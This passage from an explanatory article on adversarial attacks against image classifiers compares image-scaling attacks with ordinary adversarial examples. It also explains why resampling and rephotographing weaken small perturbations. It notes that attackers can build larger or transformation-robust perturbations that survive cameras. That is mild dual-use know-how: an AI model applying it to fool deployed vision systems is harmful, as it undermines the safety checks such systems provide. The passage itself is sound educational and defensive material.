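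In an image-scaling attack, the classifier hasn't made a mistake if it correctly labels the downscaled picture it receives. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that these attacks would succeed even if networks were robust to adversarial examples. Conversely, an attacker can make an adversarial example from a picture that is already the size the network expects, so no resizing is involved. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) says that the two kinds of attack have similar outcomes but arise in completely different ways.

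A scaling attack must also change the pixels that the program reads by much more than the usual L∞ budget allows. Copying or averaging pixels can't increase the largest change to any pixel, so if an attacker may change each value by at most 4/255, the small picture also changes by at most 4/255, which is far too little to replace a sheep with a wolf. Quiring and colleagues treat a large picture as a strong match to the original when its signal-to-noise ratio is above 25 decibels, which allows a root-mean-square change of up to about 14 brightness levels. The one-step attack on ResNet-50 needed a change of only half a level.

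### Attacks that disappear when the picture is captured again

Scaling attacks rely on exact pixel positions. Xiao and colleagues point out that cropping, filtering or rotating a picture before resizing it can disrupt these attacks, although an attacker who knows about these steps may be able to allow for them. Photographing the picture again replaces its pixel grid and would have a similar effect.

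Adversarial perturbations often fail after the image is photographed or resampled, unless the attacker designed them to survive. One reason is that resampling can blur fine detail. For example, if an image is shifted by half a pixel and each new pixel is the average of two neighbours, a wave with a frequency of f cycles per pixel keeps cos(πf) of its amplitude. The finest possible pattern, with f = 0.5, disappears, while a wave with f = 0.25 keeps 71% of its amplitude and one with f = 0.05 keeps 99%. Resampling therefore removes much more of the faint, fine noise typical of attacks on ordinary networks than it does of broad changes.

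The size of the perturbation also matters, because if it barely crosses the decision boundary, a small loss of strength can restore the correct label. Many digital attacks work for one exact set of pixel values and fail for slightly different ones. But an attacker can choose a larger perturbation, or search for one that works across many simulated shifts, blurs and lighting conditions. The printed attacks mentioned earlier survived a smartphone camera. So the fragility of the smallest perturbations doesn't show that a classifier is safe in front of a camera, and it offers no protection when an attacker can upload a file directly.

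Prediction jitter can undo an attack. Shifting an attacked image by a whole pixel moves the object and the perturbation together, and an ordinary network might then return to the correct label. A network with 100% consistency under circular shifts must give the circularly shifted image the same wrong label. Removing the dependence on the pixel grid could therefore help some attacks survive such shifts.
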